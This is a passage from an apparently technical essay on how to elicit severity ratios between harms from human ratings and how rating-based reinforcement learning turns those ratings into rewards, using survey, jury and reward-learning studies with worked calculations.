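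Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, replies that this shows what would follow if people used the scale very unevenly, without showing that they do. Plant argues that cardinality is a matter of degree, and that people who want others to understand their ratings have good reason to space the points evenly, since nobody could guess any particular uneven spacing. Two studies that Plant cites offer some support. In one, people rated their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the ratings rose almost linearly with measured height. In the other, people placed six labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and left roughly equal gaps.

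Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether people's ratings of satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted moving, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital by the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, one satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables. The probability of the event fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, though Kaiser and Oswald acknowledge some curvature.

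This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that they are evenly spaced. A straight line between ratings and departures implies evenly spaced ratings only if the chance of leaving is a linear function of how people feel. If ratings and the chance of leaving are both curved functions of how people feel, the curves could cancel out and still produce a straight line.

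None of these studies asked about the severity of side effects, so applying them to penalties is an inference. If none, mild and severe were evenly spaced, severe would be exactly twice as bad as mild, which matches penalties of 5 and 10. But Plant argues that people can space a scale evenly only if its endpoints cover the full realistic range, and that otherwise the end categories expand to include whatever is left over. This gives some reason to doubt that the three labels are evenly spaced, because "severe" is such a category if it includes everything worse than mild. Plant also relies on random differences between respondents averaging out in large samples, which doesn't help a robot that learns from one owner.

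Still, an agent can usefully check, as Plant suggests, whether a plausible departure from even spacing would change the conclusion. The choice between routes A and B changes at a severity ratio of 3, and the choice between the certain mild harm and the 20% risk changes at 5. If the user's ratio is between 1.5 and 2.5, the agent should take route B and accept the 20% risk, and a more exact figure would not change either choice. If the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 20, both choices depend on where in that range it falls.

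## How can raters be asked how much worse one harm is than another?

A designer who needs to know how many times worse one harm is than another can ask raters for more than a severity label. Safety engineers, psychologists and economists have developed several methods for this, each with its own assumption about what the answers mean. Most of the evidence concerns crimes, lawsuits, environmental damage or chatbots, so applying it to a robot's side effects is an extrapolation.

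### Categories with amounts attached

One option is to define each category by a measurable loss. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, has four severity categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of the criteria. Leaving out environmental damage, these are:

| Category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Over $10 million |
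| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

Each threshold is ten times the one below it. If we take the geometric mean of each range as its typical loss, a marginal loss is about $316,000 and a critical loss is about $3.16 million, ten times as much. Penalties of 5 and 10 differ only by a factor of 2, so an agent that used them would choose differently from one whose penalties differed by a factor of 10, both between routes A and B and between the certain mild harm and the 20% risk.

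Individual harms can be much closer together or further apart than this. A marginal loss of $900,000 is nearly as bad as a critical loss of $1.1 million, but a critical loss of $9 million is more than 80 times a marginal loss of $110,000. A designer with repair records could use the average loss in each category instead of the midpoint. The top category has no midpoint because it has no upper limit.

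This method assumes that harm is proportional to cost, which is reasonable for broken plates but not for a family's only photographs of a grandparent. Someone must also choose the dollar thresholds. The standard's foreword lists higher dollar values among the changes in that edition, and a household robot would need much lower ones.

### Ratings in proportion

In magnitude estimation, raters give numbers in proportion to how strong something seems. A researcher might tell them that a broken mug counts as 10 and ask them to give 50 to anything five times as bad. The starting value of 10 is called the modulus. Stevens used the method to study brightness and loudness, and later the severity of crimes and punishments.

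In 1964, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used such judgements to build a scale of the seriousness of crimes. It gives 1 point for a minor injury, 7 for an injury that puts the victim in hospital and 26 for a death, and the score for an incident is the sum of its points. If an agent used these scores as penalties, it would treat 27 minor injuries as worse than a death, which few people would accept.

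*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reviews this research and reports that people agree fairly well on the ratios between stimuli but choose very different units when they have no modulus. In an example from *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), one person rates two stimuli 200 and 500 and another rates them 10 and 25, so both think the stronger stimulus is 2.5 times as strong as the weaker one.

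The choice of unit doesn't matter for an agent that learns from one person and puts its task first when planning. With several raters, the designer should average each person's ratio between the harms, not the raw numbers. Suppose one person rates a mild and a severe harm 200 and 500, and another rates them 10 and 50. The raw averages are 105 and 275, a ratio of 2.6, which mostly reflects the person who used bigger numbers. The geometric mean of the two people's ratios, 2.5 and 5, is about 3.5.

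It is harder to know whether a rater who calls one harm "five times as bad" as another would accept five of the lesser harm to avoid one of the greater. Perceived brightness grows roughly as the cube root of physical intensity, so a light must be about eight times as strong to seem twice as bright. If people's sense of severity is similarly compressed, their numbers will understate the ratio that an agent should use. Kahneman and colleagues also note that magnitude ratings are generally a power function of category ratings, so the two methods can give different spacing for the same harms. An agent needs the spacing that matches the trades its user would accept, and asking about trades is the most direct way to learn it.

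### Trading one harm for another

Researchers could ask raters a trade-off question, such as how many stained rugs would be as bad as one broken window. If the answer is eight, the severity ratio is 8. Health economists compare illnesses using similar questions, such as how many people would have to be cured of one condition to do as much good as curing one person of another.

Raters can also be asked to compare gambles. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a treatment that may restore full health but may also kill. The researcher varies the probabilities until the person finds the two options equally good. For side effects, the choice would be between a certain mild harm and a severe harm with probability p. A rater who finds these equally bad treats the severe harm as 1/p times as bad as the mild one.

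Raters can give a range for the ratio instead of an exact point of indifference. Someone who would accept a 5% chance of a broken window to avoid one certain stain, but not a 10% chance, considers the window between 10 and 20 times as bad as the stain. *Estimating a Cardinal Attribute from Ordered Categorical Responses Subject to Noise* analyses a similar survey about gambles over lifetime income. Respondents' answers fall into ordered categories whose boundaries have a cardinal meaning. Some respondents answered twice, which made it possible to separate differences in people's tolerance for risk from noise in their answers.

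The counting question assumes that the eighth stained rug is as bad as the first. The gamble assumes that people weigh a harm by its probability, so a cautious rater will appear to have a higher ratio. Someone might say that five stains are as bad as one broken window, which implies a ratio of 5, but accept no more than a 5% chance of a broken window to avoid one stain, which implies 20. No single pair of penalties can reproduce both answers, so a designer might use whichever question is closer to the choices the robot will face. Some people may refuse to name a number of stains equal to a serious injury. They reject Weng's condition that enough of one harm can always outweigh another, so no severity ratio will represent their view.

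### Sliders

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people make graded comparisons with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for path Q, to 1, a strong preference for path P. Apart from noise, they assume that

slider position = (r(P) − r(Q)) / β

Here r is the user's reward for a path, and β is the difference in reward at which the user pushes the slider all the way to one end. Any larger difference gets the same answer.

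Suppose a user compares a harmless path with an otherwise identical path that causes a mild harm, and sets the slider to 0.1. If the same user sets it to 0.6 for a severe harm, the severity ratio is 6. But if the severe harm gets the maximum of 1, the ratio could be 10 or higher. The slider is least informative about the worst harms, unless the designer has users compare those harms with each other or leaves enough room at the top of the scale.

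In Wilde and colleagues' framework, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as its speed or height. Choosing one of two paths rules out all the weights that would favour the rejected path. A slider position short of either end is more informative, because without noise it leaves only the weights that produce exactly that difference. In 284 simulated runs of a driving task in which the robot picked the most informative questions, the similarity between the learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a three-way choice of P, Q or "about equal", where 1 is a perfect match. But the three-way choice already found behaviour that earned 97% of the best possible reward, so the slider could add only 3 percentage points.

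The researchers then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 participants, in which people taught a robot how to serve a drink. Participants considered which drink the robot brought, how fast it moved and whether it carried the drink over a pan or behind it. They answered ten questions with each method, plus ten more slider questions as a test. The model trained on slider answers predicted the test answers significantly better, but the test somewhat favoured that model because the test answers also came from sliders. Participants found the three-way choice easier and were not significantly more satisfied with the behaviour the robot learned from sliders.

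Individual slider positions were also noisy. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.35 after pilot trials and acknowledged that such a high value may mean their model of users is inaccurate. With that much noise, a user who meant to answer 0.1 would put the slider on the wrong side of zero about a third of the time. A robot would have to combine many answers to estimate a severity ratio.

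### Willingness to pay

Economists often measure how much people value something by asking how much they would pay for it at most. If an owner would pay $5 to prevent a stain and $60 to prevent a broken window, the broken window is rated 12 times as severe as the stain. This assumes that each dollar matters equally to the owner, which is plausible for small sums.

The most detailed argument for using payments to train AI concerns language models, which developers commonly train on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that such choices don't show which prompts matter most. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and model B slightly improves the answers to two other prompts. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but correcting the medical answer is worth 100 and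 the other improvements are worth only 0.2 each.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons within prompts can always pick the most preferred model from those available. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose model A answers a medical question better and model B writes a better poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the medical question and the other more about the poem. Their data are identical, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help. In a second theorem, they show that accurate payments for every pair of responses would be enough to find the best model.

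The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to severity labels, because they are absolute and an algorithm can compare them across situations. If a rater labels the medical error severe and the dull poem mild, the algorithm can use those labels to choose which one to fix. But a similar argument applies when the choice depends on the severity ratio, as with routes A and B. Two users with different ratios can give identical labels and still want different routes.

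Trade-off questions avoid the problem because they compare harms across situations. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries for future work.

Missing information can lead to worse results when an AI system serves many people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a trained model achieves. Suppose 51 of 100 users value option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A majority prefers A, but the average value is about 0.31 for A and about 0.75 for B. Following the majority would give a distortion of 2.4.

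### What 25,000 judgements showed

To test their proposal, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to make more than 25,000 judgements about pairs of chatbot responses. The labellers stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response. For some judgements, they instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, which is magnitude estimation with a modulus. Labellers said informally that stating a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a response. The researchers divided each labeller's payments by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

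A model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on choices. This is a limited test, because only the first model had trained on payments. The result shows that the payments weren't just noise. But if labellers systematically overvalued some kinds of improvement, the test would not reveal it, because the training and test data would share the bias.

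In a better test, labellers stated payments and choices for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. However, Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of this experiment in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, so the gap may be partly luck.

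The researchers also fully trained chatbots on the real data. The chatbot trained on payments favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out cases, barely more than the 51.1% for the one trained on choices. When the researchers weighted cases by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, training on payments did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Payments seem to have made the chatbot better at the cases labellers cared about most and worse at minor ones. Severity ratios are meant to have the same effect, but chatbot responses are very different from physical damage. A separate check also found only about 67% agreement between labellers.

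Older evidence also gives reason for caution about stated payments. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds a year from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Different people answered for each number, and Kahneman and colleagues argue that they were valuing the image of a single bird soaked in oil. Read literally, the answers imply that 200,000 dead birds are only 10% worse than 2,000. An agent with penalties based on such answers would have almost no incentive to limit the number of harms it caused.

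People are more sensitive to quantity when they see several quantities together, but their answers still don't scale with it as they should. Their answers also depend on numbers that the question happens to mention. In another study, people first said whether they would pay a particular amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, then gave the maximum they would pay. The average maximum was $20.30 when the first amount was $5, and $143.12 when it was $400.

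Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical payments by citing research that found no major difference from payments with real money, but Kahneman and colleagues report a substantial upward bias in hypothetical answers. If people exaggerated every payment by the same factor, the severity ratio would not change, but they may exaggerate payments for mild and severe harms by different factors.

### Juries that agree on punishment but not on dollars

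Research on juries directly compares rating scales with dollar amounts. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) studied punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant in addition to compensating the victim. Sunstein and colleagues' 1997 article describes the same experiment, which Exxon funded.

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short descriptions of cases in which a product had injured someone. The cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the harm. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set an amount in dollars.

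The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 responses to each case at random and taking the median. They did this repeatedly and measured how well the verdicts of one set of juries matched those of another. They also calculated how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between people or from noise.

| Question | Correlation between sets of simulated juries | Variation explained by the cases | Variation explained after ranking each person's answers |
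|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 49% | 58% |
| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 6% | 51% |

People therefore agreed far more about how severely to punish a company than about how much it should pay. Average punishment ratings were also very similar across groups defined by sex, ethnicity, income and age, with correlations above 0.96. But for the case with the highest punishment rating, 95% of simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million, a thirtyfold range.

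Sunstein and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to people choosing their own units. Setting damages is like magnitude estimation without a modulus, since the dollar scale has a zero but no upper limit or reference case. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because ranking each person's answers removes differences in unit. Taking logarithms, which reduces the effect of very large awards and different units, raised the variation explained from 6% to 42%. This is mildly encouraging for severity ratios, since a person's unit cancels out of a ratio, but the researchers did not measure agreement on the ratios.

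Raters can agree closely on ratings that don't show how much worse one harm is than another. For large companies, the case with the highest punishment rating averaged 5.14 and had a median award of $2 million. A milder case averaged 3.27 and had a median award of $300,000. The ratings differ by a factor of 1.6 and the awards by a factor of almost 7. Even an agent that learned the ratings perfectly would have little basis for choosing between these factors.

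The comparison with side effects is loose, because jurors were judging wrongdoing as well as harm. Worse injuries had no effect on outrage ratings and only a small effect on punishment ratings. To measure how bad a side effect was, researchers should therefore ask raters about the damage, not about how badly the robot behaved.

Raters also need something to compare a harm with. People who saw a case on its own tended to put it near the middle of the scale, while those who had seen other cases made sharper distinctions. In another study that Sunstein and colleagues cite, giving people examples or averages of past awards greatly reduced the spread of their own awards for pain and suffering. A reference harm such as the broken mug could likewise reduce the spread among a robot's raters. But the seabird study shows that a number in the question can shift answers towards that number, so greater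 agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy.

Discussion among raters is not a reliable remedy. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people and found that the juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median amount jurors had favoured beforehand. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reports that in 27% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had originally wanted. On a bounded punishment scale, discussion pushed low ratings down and high ratings up.

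The 1997 article suggests asking juries only for a punishment rating, then converting it to dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample. In 25 of the 28 cases, this method predicted the median award of all respondents more accurately than the jury's own dollar award did. A robot's designer could similarly ask an owner for severity labels and take the penalty for each label from a large survey. Labeling would be easy for the owner, but using the survey's penalties would replace the owner's severity ratio with an average one. A few trade-off questions could then show whether this owner's ratio is far from the average.

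## How does rating-based reinforcement learning turn ratings into rewards?

A designer can also skip the survey and use rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), which works out numbers from people's ratings alone by adjusting a reward function until it fits them. White and colleagues used RbRL in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* to teach simulated robots to run, swim and do backflips, with raters judging short clips of the robots' movement. They did not test it on side effects, so treating its rating classes as levels of harm is an inference.

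### From single steps to a score

A neural network predicts a reward for each action in each state. Raters judge whole segments, so the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards along a segment, usually with a discount, to get its predicted return R. It then rescales the returns so that the lowest among the rated segments becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

r = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Returns of −12, −2 and 8, for example, become 0, 0.5 and 1.

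Rescaling removes both the unit and the zero point. If the network added 0.2 to the reward for every step, all segments of the same length would gain the same amount and r would not change. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether a harmless step is worth 0 or −0.2. This doesn't matter if every episode has the same number of steps, but it does when a robot chooses between routes of different lengths. Without discounting, a detour of ten harmless steps leaves the total reward unchanged if each step is worth 0, but lowers it by 2 if each is worth −0.2. In Stevens's terms, the ratings fix an interval scale at best, but choosing between these routes requires a ratio scale.

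### Where one class ends and the next begins

The algorithm sets the class boundaries using the number of clips the rater put in each class. Suppose a rater labels ten clips, three as severe, four as mild and three as harmless. The algorithm sorts the clips by their rescaled returns, which are, say, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.55, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Since the rater called three clips severe, the first boundary goes halfway between the third and fourth returns, at 0.3. The second goes halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. The outer boundaries are always 0 and 1.

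This puts the right number of clips in each class, but some clips may be in the wrong class. If the network wrongly gives a harmless clip a return of 0.1, that clip takes one of the three places in the severe class. The next step is meant to correct such mistakes.

White and colleagues chose this rule because people assign the ratings in different proportions. The bottom class is wider for a rater who calls most clips bad than for a more generous one.

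### How likely is each rating?

The algorithm next calculates how likely the rater would be to put a segment in each class. Number the classes from 0 for the worst, and let class i run from boundary Bᵢ to boundary Bᵢ₊₁. The probability of class i is

P(i) = exp(−k(r − Bᵢ)(r − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(r − Bⱼ)(r − Bⱼ₊₁))

The denominator sums over all the classes so that the probabilities add up to 1. The designer chooses the constant k, which represents how consistent the rater is. A higher k makes the probabilities change more sharply from one class to the next.

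Take the clip with a return of 0.6, the boundaries 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and k = 10. The exponents are:

- severe: −10 × 0.6 × 0.3 = −1.8
- mild: −10 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.3
- harmless: −10 × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = −0.4

Their exponentials are about 0.17, 1.35 and 0.67. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.62 and 0.31, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. Mild is the most likely label, as it should be for a return between 0.3 and 0.7. Other returns give these probabilities:

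| Rescaled return | Severe | Mild | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one segment, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's label. If the rater labeled the clip at 0.6 "mild", its loss is 0.48. If the rater labeled it "severe", the loss is 2.58, and training adjusts the predicted rewards to lower the clip's return.

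An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. The agent can keep training while people rate its latest clips. When White and colleagues simulated the raters, they trained several reward networks at once and requested ratings for the segments on which the networks' predictions differed most.

### What the formula amounts to

The formula looks unusual, but it simplifies. Multiplying out the exponent gives

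−k(r − Bᵢ)(r − Bᵢ₊₁) = −kr² + k(Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)r − kBᵢBᵢ₊₁

The term −kr² is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the total. For two neighbouring classes, what remains is

ln[P(i+1) / P(i)] = k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(r − Bᵢ₊₁)

The left side is the log-odds of the higher class against the lower one. It is zero at the boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, and rises linearly with the return. For harmless against mild at a return of 0.6, the log-odds are 10 × 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.7, so harmless is about half as likely as mild, which agrees with their probabilities of 0.31 and 0.62.

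Statisticians call this an adjacent-category model. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) notes that if each pair of neighbouring categories has its own slope, the model is equivalent to multinomial logistic regression, a standard way of predicting categories. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) also interprets it as a person scoring every category with some random error and picking the highest. RbRL is unusual in not leaving the slopes free. It sets each slope to k times the combined width of the two classes, so the model treats raters as less able to tell two narrow classes apart.

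The simplified form also shows that the loss accounts for the order of the classes, contrary to the criticism in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. Cross-entropy in general ignores the order, but here the probabilities depend on it. Suppose the rater called a clip severe. The loss is 1.8 if the network puts the clip in the middle of the mild class, at 0.5. It is almost three times as large, 5.2, if the network makes the bigger mistake of putting the clip in the middle of the harmless class, at 0.85.

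### The worst class has no middle

White and colleagues state that a class is most probable when the return is exactly halfway between its boundaries and becomes less probable as the return moves away from that point, but this is wrong for the top and bottom classes. In the table, the probability of "severe" is 0.74 at a return of 0.15, the middle of the class, and 0.89 at the bottom of the class. The numerator of the formula peaks halfway, but the denominator also changes with the return.

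The claim also fails in White and colleagues' own example, which has five equal classes and k = 30. The probability of the bottom class is 0.76 at its midpoint and 0.92 at zero. The probability of a class between two others does peak, but the peak is exactly at the midpoint only in special cases, such as when the classes on either side mirror each other.

*Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) describes this pattern in a closely related psychological model of how people answer questionnaires on a six-point scale. As the trait being measured increases, the probability of the lowest answer only falls, the probability of the highest only rises, and the probability of each answer in between rises to a single peak and then falls.

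*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which proposes learning from the order of the ratings alone, repeats the mistaken claim about midpoints and relies on it to argue that RbRL can rule out the rater's true reward function. The paper's derivative of the loss includes a term with the predicted return, but the coefficients of that term add up to zero, so it drops out. The paper's broader criticism, that the loss pushes segments with the same rating towards the same return, still holds, but segments in the worst class are pushed to the bottom of the scale instead of the middle.

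Suppose the bottom class, "severe", includes both a broken heirloom and a house fire. For a clip that the rater called severe, the loss is 0.72 if the clip's return is at the class boundary, 0.31 if it is in the middle of the class and 0.12 if it is zero. If the network starts with the fire at 0 and the heirloom at 0.2, training lowers the heirloom's return toward 0, because the loss is lowest when both are at 0. An agent with that reward would treat the fire and the broken heirloom as equally bad, much as strict approval treats mild and severe harms alike.

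Training may not go that far. The loss is about five times as steep at the boundary as at the bottom, so training lowers the return less strongly as it falls. With k = 30, the probability of "severe" is already 0.96 halfway down the class, so lowering the return further barely reduces the loss. The network also predicts rewards from what it observes, so it may score the fire lower because the fire more closely resembles other bad segments. But any remaining difference comes from the network, not the ratings. White and colleagues acknowledge that RbRL doesn't try to distinguish segments within a class, and suggest following it with preference-based learning to refine the reward. For severe harms, this would mean asking people which of two severe clips is worse.

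### Boundaries that follow frequency

The class boundaries depend on how often the rater used each label, so they don't measure how far apart mild and severe harms are. Suppose a more lenient rater labels the same ten clips, with the same predicted returns, and calls one severe, two mild and seven harmless. The boundaries move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.05 and 0.3, even though the rater hasn't said how much worse severe is than mild.

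The model also separates narrow classes poorly. With the new boundaries and k = 10, even the worst clip, at 0, has only a 0.52 probability of being severe and a 0.45 probability of being mild. With the old boundaries, the probability of severe was 0.89. If severe harms are rare, the model starts out unable to predict that label with any confidence.

Training can widen a narrow class by moving the returns apart. But the spacing that results still doesn't measure harm. To see this, suppose training gives every severe clip a return of 0, every harmless clip a return of 1 and every mild clip the same return m. The boundaries are then at m/2 and (1 + m)/2, and we can calculate which m gives the lowest total loss. The severity ratio is 1/(1 − m), because a severe clip falls short of a harmless one by 1 and a mild clip falls short by 1 − m. With k = 10, the results are:

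| Clips rated harmless, mild and severe | Best return for mild clips | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 80, 15 and 5 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 5, 15 and 80 | 0.73 | 3.7 |

The most common label contributes most of the loss, so the loss is lowest when there is a wide gap in reward next to that label. Mild harms therefore get rewards close to those of severe harms when most clips are harmless, and close to those of harmless behaviour when most clips are severe. An agent choosing between three mild harms and one severe harm will prefer the mild ones only if the severe penalty is more than three times the mild penalty, so its choice could change because its rater had seen more severe clips.

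This is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result, and a real network can't place every clip freely. Code that holds the boundaries fixed during each update would also weaken the effect. Even so, the severity ratio in a reward learned by RbRL doesn't measure how much worse the rater thinks a severe harm is, because the ratio depends on k, the mix of clips and the form of the loss.

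### Twenty people, two classes

White and colleagues tested RbRL with 20 non-experts, each working on one of three simulated tasks. Seven taught a two-legged "cheetah" to run to the right as fast as possible, seven taught a jointed swimmer to move forward, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The backflip was a useful test because the simulator's built-in reward does not describe it.

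Every participant used both RbRL and preference-based reinforcement learning, in random order. They first watched examples of desired and undesired behaviour, then spent 30 minutes on each method, with a ten-minute break between the two. In RbRL they rated individual clips lasting one or two seconds, while in the preference-based method they picked the better of two such clips.

Participants gave ratings faster than preferences, averaging 14.03 a minute against 8.7. In the cheetah task, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because people had to compare very similar clips. But each preference involves two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing them (about 17) than when rating them (about 14).

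The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on preferences, or better. In the cheetah task the averages were similar, partly because one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while most agents scored above 20. White and colleagues also compared only the three best participants in the cheetah and swimmer tasks, and RbRL was consistently ahead. This is weak evidence, because choosing participants by their results removes the people for whom a method failed. RbRL also did better when one of the researchers gave the feedback, but each method was run only once per task. For the backflip, the researchers watched videos of the best agents and judged that the one trained on ratings came closer to what they wanted.

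In questionnaires, participants described giving preferences as more demanding than giving ratings and said it left them more insecure and discouraged. They also felt they had done the task more successfully with ratings. Overall, they liked neither method more than the other, though one participant favoured giving preferences because it was more challenging.

The most important limitation for severity ratings is that the study used only two rating classes. Participants could say that a clip was good or bad, which is the same kind of answer as approval or disapproval. With one inner boundary B, the formula reduces to

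ln[P(good) / P(bad)] = k(r − B)

This is ordinary logistic regression. The study is therefore evidence that people can judge clips one at a time quickly and without much strain, and that an agent can learn from those judgements. It doesn't show that non-experts can use a scale with several levels, or that an agent learns anything from the extra levels.

White and colleagues tested longer scales only with simulated raters or with one of the researchers as the rater. The simulated rater rated each segment by comparing its true return with evenly spaced thresholds. RbRL outperformed preference-based learning on both simulated tasks, two-legged and four-legged walking, but only with certain numbers of rating classes.

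### Giving each rating a target

Researchers have since changed how RbRL uses the ratings. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* adds a second objective. As well as predicting the class, the network must make a segment's return match a target number, calculated from the rating y as

target = ln(1 + α · T · y)

Here T is the number of steps in the segment and α is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.5. The second objective is the squared difference between the target and the predicted return before rescaling. This objective gives the scale a fixed unit and zero point, which the original method lacks.

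But it also fixes the ratio between severe and mild harms. Suppose severe, mild and harmless are rated 0, 1 and 2, and a segment has 50 steps. The targets are 0, 3.26 and 3.93. Compared with harmless behaviour, a mild harm lowers the target by 0.67 and a severe harm lowers it by 3.93, which is 5.8 times as much. With ten-step segments, the ratio would be about 4. The researchers chose the logarithm to keep training stable, since most early segments get low ratings, and not to measure how bad the worst behaviour was. A rater would not know that the length of a segment affected the ratio.

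The network learns how much weight to give each objective. The combined loss is

L = L_class / (2λ₁²) + ln λ₁ + L_target / (2λ₂²) + ln λ₂

where training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the network. For a given loss, the best λ² equals the loss itself, so an objective gets more weight as the network becomes better at it. If L_class is 0.5 and L_target is 2, their weights are 1 and 0.25.

In six simulated control tasks, with 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting, the combined method consistently outperformed the original. With a suitable number of classes, it also outperformed an agent trained on the task's true reward. The researchers found that number by trying several, a method that requires access to the true reward. Learning the weights helped in most settings, but in a few, fixed equal weights or the target alone did slightly better.

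### Pushing away from bad behaviour

In the original method, ratings affect the policy only through the learned reward. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, also use the rated segments to train the policy directly. They fit a normal distribution to the states and actions in each rating class except the best, and another to the agent's current behaviour. They then train the policy to differ from each of these classes, and most of all from the worst. They do this because mistakes differ in severity. In tennis, for example, missing the ball completely is a worse mistake than hitting it out.

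The ratings also don't determine how strongly to push the policy away from each class of bad behaviour. Wu and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the worst class, 0.5 for the next, then 0.25 and so on, and they describe the choice of weights as an open question. The published update subtracts the gradient of the divergence from bad behaviour, which would draw the policy towards that behaviour, while the paper's text describes pushing it away. Anyone implementing the method should therefore check the sign of this term.

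Wu and colleagues compared the method with the original on the same six control tasks, using three to six classes. The method had the higher average reward in 22 of 24 comparisons, but some of the differences were small relative to their standard errors. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the averages were 418 and 403, and both standard errors were about 60. The largest improvement is doubtful because the table gives exactly the same mean and standard error for a different task.

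### A loss that forgives wrong labels

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images. They found the original training method unstable. It calculated the boundaries separately for each small batch of training data, so a batch with only one label gave the algorithm no useful boundaries. The researchers therefore included every label in every batch.

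They also replaced cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which for one segment equals 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the label that the rater chose. Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. The new loss can't exceed 2. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, this change improved results more than any other change. The full method outperformed competing methods of getting rewards from such models in six of seven tests, each averaged over three runs. On a real robot arm, it opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for an agent trained on a simple reward for success.

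For severe harms, this tolerance has a drawback that the experiments did not measure. Suppose the network gives a severe clip a return of 0.85, in the middle of the harmless class. With the boundaries 0.3 and 0.7 and k = 10, the probability of the correct label is about 0.005. Cross-entropy would push the return down about 90 times as hard as mean absolute error does. Mean absolute error limits the effect of a rater wrongly calling a harmless clip severe, but it also makes the network slow to learn when a rater correctly reports a harm that the network missed.

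## Can a reward be learned from the order of ratings alone?

RbRL bases its class boundaries on how often a rater uses each label, so the spacing between mild and severe can change when the mix of clips changes. To avoid this, researchers have tried learning the boundaries from the data, together with the scores. They have also tried dropping the boundaries and training the reward only to put clips in the right order.

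### A hidden score cut at thresholds

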